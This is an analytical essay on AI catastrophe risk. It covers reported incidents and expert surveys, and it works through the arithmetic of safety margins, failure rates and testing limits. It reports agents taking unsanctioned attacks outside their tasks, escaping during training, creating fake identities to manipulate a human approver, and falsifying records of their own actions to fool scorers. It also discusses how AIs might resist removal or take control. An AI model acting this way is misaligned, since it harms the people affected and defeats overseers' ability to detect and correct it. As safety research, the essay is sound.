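A failure rate can't be calculated from a count of incidents alone, because nobody knows how many similar agents stayed within their limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to the news agency AAP. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI agent took two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade a human to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm.

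About 8% of the runs therefore included at least one unsanctioned action. Given sampling error, the true rate for this challenge could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The runs repeated a single task under test conditions, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

In September 2026, AISI published test results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The tests were entirely simulated and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so neither figure is a rate for the products people use.

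Astra's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it is worse aligned. To complete an attack, a model must attempt it and have the skill to finish. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The two would then be equally willing to attack, but Astra would do far more damage outside a simulation.

### Pauses and withdrawn releases

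After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The newsletter thezvi reports that the reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I think it is a good time to slow down." OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. It now requires staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

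These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent got out during a training session, and five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days, according to Infobae. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was reportedly running late too, though OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

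OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of successful correction, because the company found the fault before the public could use the model. The training pauses are weaker examples because they came after escapes. In each case the company itself decided when to stop, and nobody outside it could be sure that the repairs were good enough to justify resuming.

Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents involving its agents. The review will probably uncover more cases, so a rising count over the coming months would not show that agents are getting worse. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a low double-digit percentage of the company's computing power now goes to improving alignment.

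### What the warnings prove

People who expect graded outcomes can find much support in these incidents. Agents stole data, spent money and disrupted services, but each known case did limited damage and people could still shut the agents down. Developers learned from the incidents and changed how they train and monitor models. Misalignment was also partial within a single incident, where some agents kept to ethical limits while others broke them.

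Those who fear an all-or-nothing outcome reply that people could correct these failures only because the agents were not yet able to stop them. Their argument that we get only one try is about agents that can prevent correction. Both sides would expect people to recover from the failures of agents this weak, so even 80 recoveries are little evidence for either view. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible.

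The incidents are better evidence of how quickly people notice failures than of how powerful the agents are. OpenAI took eight days to notice anything after agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and months in several other cases, even though the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than hide from its staff. METR found that the agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries. All the falsifications it saw were small, but investigators rely on the same records, so an agent that wanted to deceive people could have used these methods to delay discovery further.

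One way to separate the two views is to compare how long people take to stop an agent with how long the agent would need to secure access they couldn't revoke. Suppose people take two months, and an agent trying to secure such access would need 16. If each new generation of models halves the agent's time, it falls to eight months, then four, then two. For the first two generations, people would still correct every failure, and the record would look as reassuring as it does now. In the third, an agent could secure that access as quickly as people could stop it.

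Nobody has measured the agent's side of this comparison for current models. Researchers could estimate it in sealed simulations by telling agents to keep their access while a team of defenders tries to remove them, and repeating this with each new model. A steady or growing lead for the defenders would support the view that failures will stay correctable, while a shrinking lead would be a warning even if every real incident still ended well. These tests would only show whether an agent can resist removal when instructed to, so researchers would also need to find out whether it would resist without being told.

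According to The Decoder, METR proposed after the July attack that investigators ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether its misbehaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's repairs address the causes. If the repairs do address the causes, similar incidents should become rare. OpenAI's list already has few incidents from after the summer, but developers have taken months to find many of these failures, so they may not have found some from the autumn yet.

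OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide misbehaviour. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods OpenAI agreed to in advance, and that the company can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

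## What experts and forecasters expect

Today's AI systems are too weak to show what happens once a system can prevent people from correcting it, so people who argue about later outcomes often cite expert forecasts. These can mislead, because disagreement among forecasters doesn't mean that any of them thinks outcomes are bimodal. If half predict disaster and half predict a golden age, each may still expect a single result. A forecaster thinks outcomes are bimodal only if her own forecast has peaks at both extremes.

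An average of several forecasts can have two peaks even if no individual forecast does. Suppose ten people each divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. If five are certain of the best outcome and five of the worst, the average is 50% at each end. Averaging can also hide two-peaked forecasts. If four people put 50% on each extreme and the other six divide their forecasts equally among the three middle outcomes, the average is 20% for every outcome.

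The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP, had to correct a related mistake. It had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the question asked what share of the panel would say that the "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. An expert who knew exactly what AI would be like in 2030, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid.

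### The AI Impacts surveys

Experts in an early survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys. It asks researchers to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table combines the 2016 results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) with the 2,704 answers in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

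| Long-run effect | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

In 2023, respondents gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 32% on average, and the three outcomes between them 68%. The mean for each extreme is about twice the median, so some respondents gave the extremes far more weight than most did. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi writes that expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense", which would make much of the 68% a mistake.

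AI Impacts notes that high hopes and dire concerns usually occur together. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This shows that many forecasts are wide, but not that they have two peaks. For example, a respondent who gave the five outcomes, from best to worst, chances of 10%, 25%, 40%, 20% and 5% would meet both conditions, yet that forecast has a single peak, at neutral.

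Only individual answers can show how many respondents hold an all-or-nothing view, but the averages set a ceiling. Suppose an all-or-nothing forecaster is someone who gives more than half her probability to the two extremes, and at least 25% to the extremely bad one. The median for that outcome was 5%, so at least half of respondents gave it 5% or more. If a share q gave it at least 25%, the average in percent must be at least

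25q + 5(0.5 − q) = 2.5 + 20q.

The actual average was 9%, so q cannot be much above a third. The true share is probably much lower, because q could reach that limit only if everyone else answered exactly 5% or exactly zero. A looser definition would include more people, such as someone who expects a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. It would still exclude anyone who gives the worst outcome no chance, as a quarter of respondents did in the previous year's survey, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*.

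AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

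Portfolio doesn't give the division among five outcomes, but it reports answers to a separate question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers measure how much probability respondents put on the worst outcomes, but not how they divided the rest. A respondent who gave 25% to extinction or disempowerment might spread the other 75% evenly across outcomes from misery to utopia, or put it all on utopia.

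### Wording and who replies

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but that machines would be able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by how people react to the questions. In 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way was 5%, but the median for this happening because people failed to control AI was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. However, different people answered the two questions, and many answers were close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so this gap may be due to chance.

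Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' 2023 invitation to take its survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for the article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some asked him to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. The five-outcome question does require this assumption, so its answers leave out futures in which nobody builds such machines, and some of those futures might be middling.

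AI Impacts replies that it kept the topic out of its invitations, paid people to take part, and asked half of them about everyday risks such as misinformation before it mentioned extinction. It also found that the median answers to four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes were 5% or 10% in 2023. These precautions are better than those of most surveys of AI researchers, but they can't rule out the bias that refusals like Dietterich's would cause. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to reply in 2024 as those who don't, the true share with that view would be 34% instead of 51%. The survey could also be biased the other way, because it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

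Other surveys give quite different results. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though respondents could take the risk seriously without ranking it first. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably.

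Expecting fast progress is also different from expecting harm, so people who agree about how quickly AI will improve may still disagree about its effects. Members of the public expected slower progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, yet Pew found that only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect.

### Where the categories begin and end

Because the two extreme categories in the AI Impacts survey have no outer limit, a broad forecast with one peak can look as if it has two. Suppose a forecaster's predictions follow a normal distribution centred on 0, the neutral point of an outcome scale, and the five categories are divided at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If her standard deviation is 1, she gives 7% to each extreme and 38% to neutral. If it is 3, she gives 31% to each extreme and 13% to each of the other categories, although her forecast still peaks at neutral.

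The labels also combine control, welfare and long-run value. AI Impacts' example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, and MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense utopia would easily qualify, even if it achieved only a tiny part of what is possible. The outcome in which people survive comfortably on an Earth protected by an AI is harder to classify. Two respondents who both expect it could give opposite answers, because one might call it extremely bad since people have permanently lost control, while the other might call it good on balance since they live well.

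A June 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. On a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic, they spread probability over both the middle and the catastrophic end. That looks more graded than bimodal, but $100 billion in losses is far less severe than extinction, and averaging might again hide individual experts who expect one end of the scale or the other.

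### Schools of thought and single numbers

Some researchers have classified experts by their public statements instead of surveying them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort the statements into three groups:

- **Dominance:** the first country or company to build superintelligence can keep it under control and gains overwhelming power over everyone else.
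- **Extinction:** people lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose their power permanently.
- **Replacement:** AI takes over many human tasks, but countries and economies continue in recognisable form.

Believers in the dominance doctrine and believers in the extinction doctrine agree that superintelligence would bring enormous power, and disagree mainly about whether people can solve alignment in time. An expert who is unsure which doctrine is right therefore has an all-or-nothing forecast about human control, though not necessarily about welfare. An expert who also takes the replacement doctrine seriously expects some middling outcomes. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the doctrines, so readers can infer little about the shape of an expert's forecast from her usual label.

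They also reproduce part of a Wikipedia list of "p(doom)" estimates, which Wikipedia describes as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The range, from 0% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky, reflects disagreement between people. Yudkowsky believes in a sharp threshold, but his forecast has only one large peak, at the worst outcomes, because he expects developers to fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

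The figures also can't all refer to the same event. The list gives 50% for Christiano, who elsewhere estimated about a 50% chance that billions would die if AI took over. If the listed figure covered only extinction, he would have to think a takeover was certain, so it probably covers other outcomes too. His recent warning, which Chivers (2026) quotes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, is about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and does not specify how many people would survive.

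A single p(doom) describes someone's whole forecast only if every outcome other than doom is close to utopia. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects this simplification. Its author expects less doom, but also doubts that humanity will attempt anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay therefore recommends AI advisers that don't flatter their users and much more attention to the welfare of AI systems. Both could improve a middling future, but would matter far less if AI were bound to bring either extinction or utopia.

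### What expert opinion can establish

Forecasters have overlooked intermediate outcomes before. Garfinkel's *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened. One failed prediction proves little, since a nuclear war could have made Russell right, but he was intelligent and well informed, and his three outcomes did not include the kind of future that followed.

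Forecasters can build a track record only on questions that get resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, said 2028. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, but skill at predicting benchmarks might not carry over to events with no precedent, and no one could score a correct forecast of extinction. Even the estimated date when machines will outperform people at every task moved 12 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

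Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The surveys are good evidence that many people who know the technology take catastrophe seriously and disagree about how likely it is, but they are much weaker evidence about the true probability.

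A forecast doesn't show how steep someone thinks the response curve is. A survey could measure this by asking each person to divide 100% among the outcomes twice, once for the future they expect and once supposing that alignment turns out slightly worse. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold might put much more probability on the worst outcome the second time, while someone who doesn't would barely change their answer. The MIT study made a slightly similar comparison when its researchers modelled cost-effective mitigations. All 24 risks fell, but five stayed above 10%. This suggests that precautions reduce harm by degrees, at least for the harms the experts expect before 2030.

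## How low the failure rate must be, and what tests can show

Since nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe, developers need a rule for deciding when a system is safe enough to use. The right rule depends on the response curve. If outcomes are graded, developers can weigh each extra precaution against the harm it prevents. If there is a threshold, they have to make it very unlikely that the system falls below it, so the possible error in their measurements matters most.

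### Margins for graded losses and for thresholds

Suppose losses are graded and a flawed system would cause an expected loss of 100 units. Each step of added safety margin takes resources worth 5 units and halves the remaining loss. The first step prevents a loss of 50 units, and the next four prevent 25, 12.5, 6.25 and about 3. The developer should add four steps and accept an expected loss of 6.25 units. If the stakes doubled, a fifth step would be worthwhile, and stakes a thousand times higher would justify about 14 steps in total. Even very large graded losses therefore don't call for unlimited caution.

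With a threshold, the developer needs an estimate of the system's alignment and an estimate of where the threshold lies, and either could be wrong. If the two errors are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σₐ and σₜ, the standard deviation of the combined error is

σ = √(σₐ² + σₜ²).

To keep the chance of being below the threshold under 5%, her estimate of alignment must exceed her estimate of the threshold by 1.64σ. A limit of 0.1% requires 3.09σ, and a limit of one in a million requires 4.75σ. Tightening the limit from 5% to one in a million makes it 50,000 times stricter but less than triples the required margin.

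That apparent advantage depends on very large errors being as rare as a normal distribution implies. The table compares the normal distribution with a common heavy-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Acceptable chance of being below the threshold | Margin if errors are normal | Margin if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 1.36σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.9σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | about 60σ |

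To learn which curve applies at the one-in-a-million level, a developer would need millions of cases in which she estimated a system's alignment and later learned how aligned it actually was. No one has any such cases for a superintelligence. She might be able to defend a 5% limit whichever curve she assumes, but a claim of one in a million depends almost entirely on the tail shape she assumes.

Measuring alignment better can remove only part of the required margin, because the threshold is also uncertain. If σₐ and σₜ are both one unit, a 0.1% limit requires a margin of 4.4 units. Perfect knowledge of the system's alignment would cut this to 3.1 units, and only better knowledge of the threshold could cut it further. The threshold for takeover depends on people's defences as well as on the AI, so studying the AI alone will not locate it.

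Developers can also use up a margin without noticing. If a company trains 20 equally aligned versions of a model and releases the one with the highest measured alignment, that score will overstate the model's alignment by about 1.9 standard deviations of measurement error on average, which is more than the whole margin for a 5% limit. Much the same happens if the company retrains one model until it passes.

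Finally, the analysis itself may be mistaken. Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that she has misunderstood the problem, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if she has, the total risk is still at least 0.1%.

### How small risks add up

A chance of failure that sounds negligible for one action can be large for a system that acts constantly. If each of n independent actions has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

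1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has a one in a million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is 63%. Keeping that chance under 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million per action. Risk also accumulates within a single long task. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a one in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong at each, it will go wrong in nearly 10% of such tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of the company's own agents gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

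The 63% figure assumes that each action carries an independent risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that there is a one in a million chance that training produced a model that always causes a catastrophe, and that otherwise the model never does. The average risk per action is still one in a million, but so is the risk over a million actions, because training has already determined whether the model causes catastrophes. A developer who knows only the average failure rate can't tell which case she is in.

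When losses are graded, a company can budget for or insure against an average of one failure per million actions. That doesn't work if a single failure is enough to end human control, because the successes can't make up for it.

### How much risk is worth taking

Limits such as 5% or one in a million have to come from a judgement about what people stand to gain. The economist Charles Jones offers a way to make that judgement in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. People can stop using it whenever they like, which ends the risk and the growth but lets them keep what they have gained. If u(c) is the value of living for a year at consumption c, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, they should stop when

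u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones sets at 6 for people today. The right side is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How long people should continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run about a 4% risk of extinction.

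The second assumption also limits the value of wealth. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, so people should refuse even infinite wealth if the chance of extinction is above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no such limit. Jones finds that people would accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their appeal as extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, a purely self-interested person might accept a risk of up to 50%.

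These figures show that two people with the same estimate of the danger can reasonably differ about the limit by a factor of eight. They don't determine what anyone should do, because economists disagree about the coefficient and Jones takes the risk of extinction as given. The model also leaves out future generations. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for the whole long-run future would tolerate far less risk, at least if people could get the same benefits later by waiting until AI was safer.

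### What clean tests can prove

Once a developer has chosen a limit on the failure rate, she needs evidence that the system meets it. If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, she sets this probability to 5%, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So if a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, she needs three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 4.7 million in total, and if she retrains the system to fix the fault, she can't simply count the earlier trials, because they tested a different system.

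Aviation regulators set a much stricter design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, according to Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. In a 1993 paper on software that must be extremely reliable, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if software has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. By the same reasoning, being 99% sure that it will run for a year requires having watched it run for 99 years without a failure.

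Engineers therefore reach such figures partly by calculation. If three separate systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system's failure rate directly, because one in 1,000 is high enough to measure. A developer could try the same with AI safeguards, but the calculation would be invalid if one fault could defeat all of them.

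Developers can test an AI faster than an aircraft because they can run many copies at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in 125 days. But a test of that length can't reveal a fault that takes a year to develop, and the 3/n rule applies only if the trials are representative of real use. OpenAI had evaluated the model it described in July 2026 before staff began using it for long tasks, but that use revealed new kinds of failure that the evaluations had not captured. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests, because the trials it recognises may provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Developers also can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world as one of the trials.

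Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, since people can use it in an effectively unlimited range of situations. He uses the aviation figure as an analogy but rejects it as a target, because alignment lacks the accident records, well-understood faults and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. He proposes instead that the evidence required should become more stringent as possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. This is sensible, but developers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

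He also examined ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share that do could be as high as 28%. The same arithmetic limits what a handful of safety tests with no failures can show.

Tests are worst at detecting flaws that are rarely triggered. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has no catastrophic flaw and a 10% chance that it has one that appears in one in a billion situations. After a million clean trials, that 10% should fall only to 9.99%.

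### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models, with up to four layers, would produce a particular word fragment, which in some cases was less than once in ten million inputs. Their more successful method was importance sampling, in which the tester chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the output and then corrects for that choice. For example, if an output occurs once in a billion ordinary inputs but is 100,000 times as common among the chosen ones, the tester will see it about once in 10,000 trials and can calculate the original rate.

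In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues measured the chance, however small, that each request in a sample would draw a harmful answer from a model. They observed how the highest of these chances grew as the sample got larger, and extended the trend to predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many requests. The forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions.

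If these methods work on the systems that matter, they could cut the number of trials a developer needs by a factor of 1,000 or more. But importance sampling requires some idea of which inputs are dangerous, and extending a trend requires the worst cases to resemble slightly less bad ones. Both methods would miss the isolated spike that Cross and colleagues constructed, in which an AI with otherwise excellent values rates the worst state highest. The methods are more promising for misconduct that ranges gradually from common to rare than for a model that behaves perfectly until it has a real chance of taking control.

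### Whether tolerance shrinks to zero

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a stronger claim. As AI becomes more capable, he argues, the amount of alignment error that people can tolerate falls towards zero, while checking that a system meets the standard becomes impossibly difficult. His starting point is a rule that safety engineers use for accidents. If an accident would kill N people, its acceptable frequency F must satisfy

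F × N^α ≤ k,

where k is a constant and α is at least 1. More capable systems can do more damage, so the acceptable chance of catastrophe falls, and the acceptable alignment error falls with it.

The proof requires the possible damage to grow without bound. If society would accept an accident that killed 1,000 people once every 1,000 years, and α is 1, it should accept at most a one in eight billion chance per year of an accident that killed all eight billion people. If α is 2, the limit is about one in 6 × 10¹⁶. Both limits are far stricter than anything a developer could demonstrate, but they are above zero and stop falling once AI can kill everyone. For the limit to keep falling, Yao would need to count harms that can grow indefinitely, such as suffering on a cosmic scale.

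His argument also requires every alignment error, however small, to carry some fixed risk of catastrophe. This may be false if there is a threshold. In the railway example with only two outcomes, an AI that rated the crash below 0.9 became safer as its power increased, even though the correct rating was 0. If errors below a certain size are harmless, the tolerable error can't fall below that size, however little risk people accept. A steep response curve is alarming near the threshold, but it also makes it possible to stay a safe distance away.

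Cross and colleagues give a better argument that tolerance for error shrinks. In their finite model, the share of states that an AI can safely misjudge falls as the world gets more complicated. But that result holds only if the AI can be badly wrong about individual states.

Yao next claims that safe systems are so rare that training will never find one. He tries to prove that the neural network settings that are safe by a given margin occupy no volume among all possible settings. The proof fails if any network exceeds the required margin. Because the margin changes continuously with the settings, a small enough change leaves that network safe, so the safe settings around it do occupy some volume. Yao's own simulation is also evidence against his claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 0.372% met his safety standard, or about one in 270.

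Yao's result about checking is more solid. If a system takes inputs of m bits, deciding whether any of the 2ᵐ inputs makes it behave unsafely belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. With 30 bits there are about a billion inputs. But the result concerns the systems that are hardest to check, and developers might be able to build easier ones. Yao replies that a capable, misaligned AI will seek out the situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about a system's worst inputs, but it doesn't show that every system is as hard to check as the hardest.

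Yao also argues that powerful AI would need an error rate below one in a billion. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would make a billion in 11.6 days, so he predicts about 31 catastrophes a year at that error rate. This treats every error as a catastrophe, although his definition of error includes any harm at all. The required error rate depends on what share of errors are catastrophic. If one error in a million were, an error rate of one in a billion would lead to a catastrophe about once in 32,000 years. If every error were, that rate would be much too lax, because keeping the risk over a century below 1% would take an error rate of about three in 10¹⁵.

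### Whether safety work makes failure worse

A quite different objection is that a safety margin may be harmful even if developers can build one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher before she fell, so a friend who cared about her would refuse to hand it over. Their argument about AI has four premises:

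1. A serious safety failure will happen, for example one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and want anyone who rejects it to identify the false premise.

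The claim that failure is certain is the natural one to question. If the yearly chance of failure halved every two years while the possible damage doubled every three, the expected damage would fall by about 11% a year, and failure might never come. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, which may limit how reliable they can be, and even a small yearly risk makes failure nearly certain eventually if it persists. They add that safety, unlike destruction, requires increasing precision.

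They concede that the argument changes if damage has a maximum. A climber already high enough to die in a fall loses nothing more by climbing higher. An example shows how much depends on this maximum and on what developers do with the safety they gain. Suppose the first five generations of AI would cause 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of damage if they failed, and each later generation would also cause 10,000. Each generation has one chance to fail, and the first failure ends development. Safety work cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 10% per generation.

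| What developers do | Expected damage without safety work | Expected damage with safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue until something fails | 703 | 6,643 |
| Stop after the third generation | 15.5 | 9.1 |

If developers continue regardless, safety work makes the expected damage of the first failure more than nine times as large, as Cappelen and colleagues predict. If they stop, it reduces the damage by about 40%. The example leaves out the benefits of AI, and the top row also leaves out the value of the extra generations that people enjoy before a failure that will happen anyway. Still, stopping has a much greater effect than safety work in either column.

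A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI Safety* makes a related objection, that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky propose is to pause or halt development. This is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk. A pause keeps AI less powerful, so the third premise is false for a pause. The argument works best against techniques that make powerful AI reliable enough to sell, and so help pay for the next generation.

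People might also learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety work is harmful in one climb, it is harmful in every later climb for the same reason. They admit they have no decisive reply to the view that a severe first failure would lead people to give up dangerous AI forever, while a mild one would not. That hope is reasonable only if people can still act on what they have learned after the severe failure, and they could not do so after a failure beyond the threshold for takeover.

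### What developers promise

A safety margin is useful to the public only if developers commit to one and show that they have it. Aviation and other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Making this argument requires someone to set a limit on acceptable risk.

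In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what safety cases for advanced AI might contain. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Anyone could then check whether that bound fell below a required threshold. Anthropic stressed that these were only sketches and that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

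OpenAI's standard for safeguards is a matter of judgement, because it sets no maximum probability of severe harm. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the High level of dangerous capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One reader could take "sufficiently" to mean a 5% chance of such harm, and another a one-in-a-million chance. If errors are normally distributed, the one-in-a-million standard would need nearly three times the margin of the 5% standard.

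The levels also covered only some of the relevant abilities. In 2025 OpenAI applied them to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and undermining safeguards in a separate research category, because these did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. An AI trying to escape human control would need several of the abilities in the research category.

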